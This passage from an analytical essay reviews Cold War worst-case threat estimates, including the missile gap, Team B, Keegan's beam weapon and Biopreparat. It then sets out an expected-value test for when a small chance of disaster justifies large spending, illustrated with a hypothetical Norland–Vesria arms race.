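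The figures for 1960 come from Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The later figures for 1961 and 1964 are also American estimates, which analysts made with much better information. Even 10 to 25 may have been too high for 1961. According to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets only ever deployed four launchers for their first ICBM, all at one site.

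Thielmann blames much of the trouble on people confusing what the Soviets *could* deploy with what they probably *would*. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of what the Soviets could deploy, and people compared them with actual American plans. This is a fair criticism of worst-case planning, but it does not explain the whole error, because the joint forecast of February 1960 was meant to describe the probable Soviet programme and was still about ten times too high.

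In August 1960, analysts had so little evidence that they conceded, in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site away from the test range. They therefore outlined three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one and the Air Force the largest. The Army's intelligence chief, who preferred the smallest, objected that much of the evidence was negative and that to reject it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". His point was that if repeated searches find no launch sites, there are probably not many.

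The Army came closest in estimating the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

The overestimate of Soviet missile numbers gave the Air Force an argument for more missiles and John F. Kennedy an issue for his presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, Khrushchev said that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. An internal CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, concluded in 1968 that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused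 it.

### McNamara's hedge

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, took office in January 1961 with orders to close the missile gap with the Soviet Union. After three or four weeks, he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he discovered that the gap was in America's favour. The build-up went ahead anyway. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, another 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

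McNamara (1967) said in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. In 1961 the Soviets had very few ICBMs but could have built a great many. There was no evidence that they meant to, but he could not rule it out, so the United States built first as insurance. McNamara admitted that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. In a later interview with the National Security Archive he said "we were wrong", because the planners had built to match what the Soviets were capable of in seven years, and the Soviets did less.

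McNamara's rule is more disciplined than Cheney's because the word "plausible" excludes some fears and the rule has a stopping point: enough weapons for the United States to destroy the Soviet Union as a society after absorbing an all-out surprise attack. By his figures, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads of about that size. Some of the excess was insurance against losses in a first strike, and some was political. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that Congress would find 1,000 Minuteman missiles "acceptably large", but that McNamara could not show that number to be necessary (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

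McNamara also warned that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would build more missiles to overcome it. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Yet in the same speech he announced a missile defence directed at China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

McNamara's timing was unlucky, because the Soviet build-up that he said had not happened was then under way. By the Pentagon's own count, the Soviet Union went from 340 operational ICBM launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967.

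### Forecasts that were too low

That build-up was central to Wohlstetter's case against the idea that Americans habitually exaggerate Soviet forces. For *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards. Each of the 51 forecasts whose target dates had passed gave a range, which he compared with the number the Soviets actually deployed.

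The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 of 51 cases, and the top in only 9. On average, the middle forecast was 67 per cent of the eventual number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine-launched missiles. These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction at the time. When Wohlstetter looked only at the further growth that forecasters had to predict, the actual increase in ICBMs averaged three times the increase in the middle forecast.

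He found underestimates even in the missile gap forecasts. Analysts expected far too many Soviet ICBMs but far too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and for 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. The Americans had assumed that the Soviets would give priority to targeting the United States rather than Europe.

Wohlstetter gave two reasons for the later run of low forecasts. The public humiliation of the missile gap encouraged forecasters to err in the opposite direction, and many Americans assumed the Soviets shared their belief that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter anyone. In 1965 McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's, but by the early 1970s they had more missiles than the United States.

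This is strong evidence against the view that officials always inflate a threat, but it is weaker than "49 out of 51" suggests. The forecasts cover the same few weapons in the same few years, so one mistake about how far the Soviets meant to go would produce most of the errors. The sample also begins in 1962, after the worst overestimates and the first decisions on how many Minuteman missiles to build.

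Wohlstetter also argued, independently of the count, that a high estimate of enemy forces need not cause a large response, because it can make responding look hopeless. McNamara rejected a full missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviets to have too many missiles. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on air defences against bombers in the early 1950s partly because planners underestimated how soon missiles would replace bombers.

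The forecasts cannot show why the Soviets built so much. McNamara came to believe that America's excess weapons had "stimulated" the Soviet buildup. If he was right, his hedge helped create the danger it was meant to guard against. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, builds on Wohlstetter's work to reject that explanation. The Soviet force grew rapidly after 1965, which is consistent with both views.

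### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

Wohlstetter had written that it would be unfortunate if Americans now swung from understatement to the opposite extreme. Some of them did so two years later, in 1976, when George Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed a group of outside experts to write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led this "Team B", which had twelve weeks to do the work. Its advisers included Paul Wolfowitz, who pressed for action against Iraq 25 years later. The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

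Team B mainly complained that the agencies counted weapons, neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and said, and assumed that those leaders thought like Americans. This was reasonable after the forecasts of the 1960s. Team B itself believed that the Soviets sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Anti-submarine warfare shows how far Team B's worst-case reasoning could go. Missile submarines were the safest part of the American arsenal because the Soviets could not find them. The intelligence agencies' 1975 estimate gave the Soviets "little potential" for detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B disagreed, arguing that destroying these submarines was one of Moscow's highest priorities and that Soviet scientists had worked on the problem since the late 1950s. Since the mid-1960s, it said, they had put great effort into non-acoustic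 methods, which look for signs such as a submarine's wake or magnetic trace instead of listening for its engines, and spending had risen for a decade. Team B therefore found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems".

A simpler explanation is that the research had not worked, but Team B does not consider it at that point in the argument.

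An example with invented numbers shows Team B's mistake. Suppose that analysts start by giving a 60 per cent chance that the Soviet research has failed, a 30 per cent chance that it has produced a system American intelligence would notice, and a 10 per cent chance that it has produced one the Soviets can hide. The analysts look and find nothing, which rules out the second possibility. The other two chances stay in the same proportion but must now add up to 100 per cent, so the chance of failure rises to about 86 per cent and the chance of a hidden system to about 14 per cent. Team B was therefore partly right, because finding nothing makes a hidden system more likely, but it also lowers the chance that the Soviets have any working system, hidden or not, from 40 per cent to about 14 per cent.

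Team B's reasoning did not allow a failed search to lower its estimate of the threat. Finding a Soviet detection system would have confirmed the fear, and when American intelligence found none, Team B took this as a hint of concealment. Since either result would have raised the alarm, the search could not test whether the fear was justified. In 1960 the Army's intelligence chief had considered a similar lack of evidence, the missing launch sites, and drawn the opposite conclusion to Team B's.

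Team B ends the passage by appealing to a small chance. It could not forecast the probability of Soviet success "with any assurance whatever", but was "certain that these probabilities are not zero". That is true of almost any probability, and it does not contradict the earlier judgment of "little potential". The members also asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists with access to evidence that the Navy was withholding, which was the right remedy and would have been a better end to the passage.

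Nobody has since shown that the Soviet Union could reliably track American missile submarines across the open ocean. Team B also overestimated Soviet bombers, suggesting that the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had fewer than half that number. Its members warned, too, of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983. Advocates of new American missiles soon spoke of a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, when the Soviets might be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued that even if such a strike had been possible in theory, its outcome was very uncertain and the rest of the American force would still have deterred it.

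Opinion on the exercise remains divided. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but that its members represented only one segment of opinion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing faults that still weaken American assessments of rivals, such as judging each Soviet weapon in isolation.

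### When planning for the worst helped

Worst-case planning helped most when officials used it to protect existing forces. In February 1960 analysts were badly wrong about the number of Soviet missiles but right that the number would not be decisive, because the United States had bombers in the air, missiles at sea and some launch sites that could survive an attack. These precautions were useful whether the Soviets had 10 missiles or 400. Extra missiles built to match a forecast were much less useful if the forecast was wrong, and they made matters worse if McNamara was right about the Soviet response.

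Worst-case estimates also helped when they led governments to gather better intelligence. The Alsos mission, the U-2 and the satellites cost far less than the arsenals whose size they could have informed, and better photographs cut the estimate of Soviet ICBMs by about nine-tenths in a single year. But the benefit depended on leaders being willing to act on reassuring evidence. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not do so after Alsos found documents in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

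The hydrogen bomb is the strongest example in favor of investing heavily, since the Soviets were working on it and a late start would have set the United States back years. But the scientists had given it a better than even chance of success, so Truman did not need a rule that treats small chances as certainties. The closest thing to a test of that rule came in 1961, when McNamara hedged against a Soviet build-up for which he had no evidence. The build-up came later than he had planned for and eventually grew larger than his department had forecast, but historians still cannot say how much of it he caused.

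## How often did a feared secret weapon turn out to be real?

In 1960 nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could build long-range missiles, and the argument was over how many it had. Governments have also spent money on weapons that might not exist, or even be possible, because a rival seemed close to having them. The table lists ten such fears, eight American and two Soviet.

| Date | Fear | Spending | Outcome |
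|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–49 | US: a Soviet atomic bomb | Intelligence and test detection, on top of America's own bombs | Real, almost four years before the date thought most probable |
| 1953–73 | US: Communist mind control | Perhaps $10–25 million on MKULTRA | Nobody found a reliable method |
| 1958 | US: a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber | Nearly $1 billion on an American one, some of it before the alarm | No such bomber, though a Soviet research project existed |
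| 1969–73 | US: a Soviet lead in "polywater" | Small research grants | Ordinary water with impurities |
| About 1970 | USSR: secret American biological weapons | Biopreparat, a network of institutes | The United States had stopped in 1969 |
| 1972–95 | US: Soviet psychic spying | About $20 million | No useful intelligence |
| 1976 | USSR: the US Space Shuttle as a weapon | Buran, a Soviet shuttle | The Shuttle was mainly civilian |
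| 1977 | US: a Soviet particle-beam weapon | A larger laser weapons programme | The suspect site was testing rocket engines |
| 1979–92 | US: Soviet biological weapons | Mostly intelligence work and diplomacy | Real, and larger than suspected |
| 1998–2004 | US: a hafnium bomb | Millions of dollars | Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect |

### The bomber and other false alarms

On 1 December 1958, the American trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, which could in theory stay up far longer than any aircraft that burned fuel. President Eisenhower replied that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the report. According to *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016), a history of American and Soviet nuclear aircraft, the bomber existed but had ordinary engines and had not yet flown.

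The secret estimates were more cautious than the magazine, but they were based on little more evidence. In December 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could fly a test aircraft with a reactor within a few years, while the Air Force thought a prototype might already be flying. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress the next year that any date was "purely a matter of conjecture".

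The report was useful to Americans who wanted a nuclear bomber of their own. Aviation Week's retrospective *1958* calls the story an elaborate hoax that helped extend American funding for a few more years. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind it. But Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* notes that General Electric, which was developing an engine for the American bomber, had prepared a briefing three weeks earlier with strikingly similar drawings of the Soviet plane. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, after it had cost nearly $1 billion, or about $12 billion in today's money (Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025)).

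The Soviets really were working on nuclear aircraft, partly because the Americans were. They gave the idea little priority until their spies learned of a December 1955 flight in which an American bomber carried a reactor to test its radiation shielding. Soviet scientists made a similar flight in 1961, found that they could not shield the crew adequately, and gave up. Garthoff observes that American estimates of the Soviet project rose and fell more with the fortunes of the American project than with any news from Russia.

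MKULTRA, the CIA's research into controlling behaviour, began in 1953, when officials feared that the Communists had learned to "brainwash" prisoners of war in Korea. The CIA gave people LSD and other drugs, sometimes without their knowledge, but found no dependable way to control behaviour. The agency's director had most of the files destroyed in 1973, so nobody can give a full account of the costs or results.

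Polywater was a supposed new form of water, thick and slow to boil, that Soviet chemists reported making in narrow glass tubes. Although it was not a weapon, the Pentagon funded research on it to avoid falling behind. An American chemist then showed that its spectrum resembled the spectrum of his own sweat, and by 1973 its main Soviet proponent had accepted that the samples were impure.

The psychic research lasted much longer. From 1972 the CIA, and later the military, paid for experiments in "remote viewing" (describing distant places by thought alone), partly because the Soviets were studying such powers. The last version of the program was called Stargate. In a 1995 review for the CIA, a statistician thought the laboratory results showed a real effect and a psychologist did not, but the review found that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation.

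The idea of a hafnium bomb came from an American experiment, not from signs of a rival's project. In 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist in Texas, claimed to have used a dental X-ray machine to release energy stored in the nuclei of a form of hafnium. His claim led to a Pentagon programme to develop a bomb, according to the Stanley Center. The claimed effect was a million times stronger than nuclear theory predicted, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting results on a long-lived nuclear isomer of hafnium have wider implications*. A panel of senior scientists called it "a priori implausible" in 1999, and two later experiments found no sign of it (Fourmilab, summarising Sharon Weinberger's book *Imaginary Weapons*). Congress ended the programme in 2004.

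### Keegan's beam weapon

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, spent years watching a strange site near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia. He became convinced that the Soviets were building a weapon there to fire beams of charged particles at incoming missiles. The CIA and its nuclear specialists disagreed. Keegan retired in January 1977 and went public, and that May Aviation Week (1977) warned of a weapon that might soon be capable of "neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force". Such a defence would have given the Soviets a nearly decisive advantage, because they could have attacked without fearing retaliation.

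Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, compares Keegan's evidence with what visitors found at the site in September 1992:

| Clue | Keegan's side's reading | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long with thick concrete walls | A particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall for three test reactors |
| Steel spheres 18 metres wide, sunk in granite | Stores for energy from nuclear explosions or generators | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
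| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for the beam tubes | Rocket propellant |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Tests of the beam | Tests of reactors for rockets |

The Soviets were developing a nuclear rocket, which heats hydrogen in a reactor and blasts it out of a nozzle. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had complained in 1977 that Keegan's case depended on a group of worst-case assumptions, and that such cases are never right. "Never" is too strong, because several odd clues can share one sinister cause, but here the rocket was a single harmless explanation for all five.

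The Americans could have found that explanation at the time. They had spent years testing nuclear rocket engines in Nevada, so they knew what such a site looked like, including its hydrogen tanks and flames. Comparing the sites systematically would have taken almost no effort. Yet Pike finds no indication that anyone proposed a nuclear rocket as the explanation, perhaps because the United States had cancelled its own before the Soviet tests began, and analysts saw no reason for anyone to want one. The Soviets also made the site harder to identify by scheduling tests when no American satellites were overhead.

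Keegan also forecast that the site would be fully operational by 1980. If the government had written down in 1977 what an operational beam weapon should look like from above, it could have checked three years later. Instead, the fear shifted to a different test site, Saryshagan. Phyllis Schlafly's sympathetic newspaper column *Laser Weapons and Particle Beams* quoted an unnamed defence official who said that new intelligence from Saryshagan showed Keegan had been "about 90% correct". Soviet scientists did work on laser weapons, and they used a reactor at Semipalatinsk for some of that research. Keegan was therefore right about a general Soviet interest in such weapons, but he had claimed that a breakthrough was imminent at a particular site.

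President Carter and his defence secretary publicly rejected the claim, but their administration expanded research on beam weapons. According to Pike, the furore provided the political impetus. A space-based laser project began in 1978 and others followed. They later became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Garthoff writes that the fear of Soviet beams led to far more American spending than the fear of nuclear bombers had.

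### The bomb that came early

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

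In June 1947 the analysts had even tried to work out a worst case. They assumed that the Soviets would progress as fast as the Americans had, and gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that, so even a government that planned for this worst case would have been late.

The analysts' main error was to trust pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had too little good uranium ore. They had better evidence from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. The works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, so the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that this was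 impossible because of the surveys.

### Biopreparat

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to greatly expand their programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under civilian cover, as well as five military ones.

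American intelligence noticed little of this. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the programme, call American information from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted out over the city. At least 68 people died. When rumours reached the West that October, the CIA thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. By March 1980 intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme there, according to the Office of the Historian's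 *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but not that the plant was still producing them.

The Soviets blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he came to doubt the American explanation. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives his reasons. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, so US intelligence analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. But Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him distrust the sources. US agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. Although his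 doubts were reasonable, Meselson was wrong when he called the Soviet account "completely plausible" in 1988.

Studies from the 1950s had already shown that people who inhale anthrax may not fall ill for weeks, so one cloud could explain all the deaths, but researchers rediscovered those studies only later. The Soviet Union held the decisive evidence. When Meselson's team was finally able to visit in 1992 and 1993, they saw tissue from the victims' chests and learned where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

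Even if that map had been available in 1980, it would have proved only that one military site had released anthrax. Meselson thought the leak was at most a gram, small enough to have come from permitted defensive research, while American analysts thought it was pounds. To learn the size of the whole programme, the West needed either inspections, which the treaty did not provide for, or insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992. Documents that Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s had "understated the problem".

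### What the Soviets feared

Biopreparat was itself partly a response to a false alarm. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had all attended briefings where the secret police claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In 1972 Soviet officials toured the former American laboratories, which were being converted to cancer research, but the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. The Americans had also encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s by running a deception campaign that falsely implied they had a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

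Research funding was a motive alongside fear. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern biology and reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The official papers are still secret, so historians cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

Suspicion played a clearer part in the decision to build Buran, the Soviet space shuttle. NASA had justified its own Shuttle by saying that it would make launches cheaper. Soviet researchers calculated that it would cost more than ordinary rockets, so they concluded that the savings were a cover story for a military purpose. They were right about the costs, but the promised savings were a bad forecast rather than a cover story. The Americans were "lying to themselves", in the words of The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* (2020).

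The decree that approved Buran, dated 17 February 1976, listed countering the likely adversary's military use of space as its first aim. It also specified a payload close to that of the US Shuttle. A well-known Soviet study argued that the Shuttle could dive towards Moscow, drop a nuclear bomb and climb away again. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020), the study did not account for the fact that the Shuttle's cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry. Several veterans of the Soviet space programme later said that this study had led to Buran, but its sponsor signed it five weeks after the decree, so at most it strengthened a decision already made.

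Efraim Akim, who helped promote the study, later explained that Soviet commanders had reacted predictably because they knew a first strike "would be decisive in a war". They had some reason for suspicion, as the Pentagon was an important customer for the Shuttle and planned to launch it from a military base in California. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988. Soviet space officials complained that it took money from more successful work, according to National Geographic's *Two prototype space shuttles in Russia*.

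### Why the table gives no clean base rate

A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, is a natural starting point for judging a new alarm. The table gives at least three, depending on what "coming true" means. In six of the ten cases (60 per cent), the rival really was working on the thing feared or something close to it: the atomic bomb, nuclear aircraft, polywater, psychic powers, beam weapons and Soviet biological weapons. In two cases (20 per cent), the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological weapons, the weapon itself was real. In none did the rival gain lasting dominance. Someone asking for money will be tempted to quote the 60 per cent figure, but the decisive-advantage argument depends on how often a rival gained lasting dominance.

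None of the three is a fair estimate, because these cases are not a random sample. Psychic spies are remembered because they make a good story, but an alarm that an analyst checks and drops within a week leaves little trace. Programmes that were successfully kept secret are missing too. In 1988 an honest compiler might have listed Sverdlovsk as unproven, and there may be other programmes from which nobody has defected. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Stalin wanted to keep even the 1949 test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up.

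The rate also depends on whose alarms count. Keegan's superiors and the CIA rejected his claim, and Eisenhower dismissed the report of a nuclear-powered bomber in flight. Leaving out these two alarms raises the share of real weapons from a fifth to a quarter. The cases are not independent either, since nine of the ten come from a single rivalry and the same magazine spread two of the alarms.

The table cannot show whether a one per cent estimate is too high or too low, because even ten independent, randomly chosen cases would prove little about rare events. If one feared weapon in a hundred gave its owner lasting dominance, ten such cases would still include no dominant weapon about 90 per cent of the time. Fifty false alarms would likewise prove little about Cheney's one per cent.

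Past cases are more useful for sorting alarms by whether the feared weapon depends on an effect that has been reliably demonstrated. Mind control, polywater, psychic powers and the hafnium bomb all lacked such evidence, and all four came to nothing. The United States had already built both atomic bombs and biological weapons when it underestimated the Soviet ones. This rule is suspiciously neat, because it is easy to find one after the results are known. Nuclear fission was also a surprising new effect in 1938, but other laboratories confirmed it within weeks, which never happened with the hafnium effect. Asking several independent laboratories to repeat an experiment is inexpensive and worth doing before anyone funds a weapon.

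### Four years of monopoly

The American atomic bomb is the best historical test of whether a real breakthrough brings lasting dominance. The United States was the only country with the bomb for a little over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though Japan was already losing and historians dispute how much the bomb contributed.

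The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. It did not stop Stalin from tightening his control over Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year, until he lifted the blockade. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the aircraft or invading Western Europe. But CIA analysts at the time thought he was unlikely to attack the West anyway, and Steury writes that later research has supported them.

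Part of the reason is that the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and its leaders were unwilling to start another world war to keep their lead. A more ruthless government might have tried, so the episode does not prove that a four-year monopoly can never be decisive. Using the bomb also helped rivals catch up by showing them that it worked. Steury calls that certainty an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets, who also had spies in the American project and captured German scientists.

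The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, was shorter. The Soviets first tested a device partly powered by fusion nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. A lead in AI might last longer if the technology could improve itself, which none of the weapons in the table could do.

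## When does a small chance justify a large investment?

A government cannot learn from past alarms whether the chance of a decisive breakthrough is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. It still has to decide how much to spend, and that decision depends on more than the chance of a breakthrough and the size of the loss.

Call the chance of the disaster *p* and the loss if it happens *L*. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. Now suppose a programme costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the danger, so that the chance of disaster falls from p to p × (1 − r). The expected loss falls by p × r × L, and the programme pays for itself only if that saving exceeds its cost:

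p × r × L > C

Norland's advisers gave the minister a p (one in a hundred) and an L (everything Norland has), but they never gave an r.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a $50 trillion loss, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. Removing the danger entirely would be worth $500 billion, but a programme that removes 5 per cent of it is worth only $25 billion. If the programme costs $30 billion, the government should turn it down, even if everybody agrees about the threat.

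In a weapons race, r is the chance that the programme prevents Vesria from dominating Norland, given that Vesria would otherwise have done so. This differs from the chance that the programme produces a working weapon. Norland's engineers could build one and r could still be near zero, if it arrived a year after Vesria's.

### The missing number

Governments leave r out in practice too. For *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) searched the US Department of Homeland Security's publications extensively and found only one reference to a numerical estimate of risk reduction. (This is the political scientist John Mueller, not RAND's Karl Mueller.) They found no figure for the likelihood of an attack, only words such as "high" and "persistent".

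The department often ranked targets by adding a score out of 80 for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that scored 80 and 0 would therefore outrank one that scored 50 and 20, even though the first had no chance of being attacked and would have ranked last if the scores were multiplied.

Mueller and Stewart therefore had to assume an r, and they chose a generous one. They supposed that the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security, compared with 2001, had removed 45 per cent of the risk. They then worked out the net benefit for attacks of different sizes. These are their results for a nuclear explosion at Grand Central station in New York, with losses of $5 trillion:

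| Yearly chance of the attack without the spending | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$73 billion |
| 1% | −$53 billion |
| 5% | $38 billion |
| 10% | $150 billion |
| 100% | $2,175 billion |

The table shows the effect of Cheney's rule in dollars. At a 1 per cent chance, the programme loses $53 billion a year. If officials treat that chance as a certainty, the same programme seems to gain more than $2 trillion. The programme breaks even if it prevents one such explosion every thirty years, a yearly chance of about 3.3 per cent.

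The calculation somewhat understates the programme's benefits because it counts one kind of attack at a time, while the same agents and scanners guard against several. Mueller and Stewart also left out large costs, including private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But readers who disagree with their assumptions can replace them, which they can't do when an agency publishes none.

Officials who do not know r can work out how large it would have to be to justify the spending. A $100 billion programme against a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 trillion has to remove at least 20 per cent of the danger. An official who could not estimate r from scratch may still have a view on whether 20 per cent is believable. If officials agree on p and r, they can solve for L instead. Spending $100 billion to remove 5 per cent of a 1 per cent danger makes sense only if the loss would be at least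 $200 trillion.

### When the programme is dangerous too

Suppose that the programme worth $25 billion also raises the chance of a second, equally large disaster, such as a war, by 0.1 percentage points. The added risk has an expected cost of $50 billion, so the programme does $25 billion more harm than good, even before counting its own cost.

If *q* is the chance that the programme adds, the test becomes:

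(p × r − q) × L > C

In the example, p × r is 0.05 percentage points and q is 0.1, so the figure in brackets is negative and a larger L makes the programme look worse. Advocates usually answer doubts about a threat by pointing to the stakes, but that reply has no force when the remedy can cause a disaster of the same size, because the stakes then count equally on both sides. It has some force when only one disaster is in question, though unlimited stakes cause problems of their own.

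Nobody can measure q. The programme in the example does more good than harm if it raises the risk of war by 0.04 percentage points, but more harm than good at 0.06. Events that Friedman's officials called "remote" chances happened 12 per cent of the time, and neither those officials nor anyone else could have told a rise of 0.04 points from one of 0.06. For many large programmes, nobody knows whether they make the country safer.

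### Why "whatever it costs" rarely follows

A programme can pass the test as a whole and still be too big. Take the same 1 per cent chance of losing $50 trillion, and suppose that Norland can buy protection in three steps:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the danger removed | Extra benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measures | $5 billion | 3% | $15 billion |
| Larger programme | $5 billion | 2% | $10 billion |
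| Maximum effort | $10 billion | 1% | $5 billion |

The three steps together cost $20 billion and bring $30 billion of benefit, so the advisers can truthfully say that the maximum effort is worth the money. But the last step costs $10 billion and brings only $5 billion of benefit, so Norland would do better to skip it.

Returns usually diminish like this because people tend to take the cheap and effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart give the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where the authorities put up warning signs before they rebuild the highway. Mueller and Stewart also credit much of the protection since 2001 to alert passengers and passers-by, at no cost to the taxpayer.

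Advocates of a crash programme can reasonably reply that half the money spent on the Manhattan Project would not have produced half a bomb. In a project like that, r may stay near zero until spending reaches some minimum and then jump, so a modest attempt to win the race could be the worst choice. That is a reason to spend the minimum if Norland competes at all, but it does not justify spending more. It also does not apply to measures that do not depend on winning, such as making Norland's existing forces harder to disable.

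Other threats also compete for the same money. If a dollar spent on detecting epidemics prevents $3 of expected loss, Norland should fund that before the second step in the table, which prevents $2 per dollar. In general, spending on one danger should stop when the next dollar would prevent more loss elsewhere. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books (2008), saw this tradeoff in Iraq, where the occupation tied down so much of the American military that the United States could no longer use force to apply Cheney's doctrine anywhere else.

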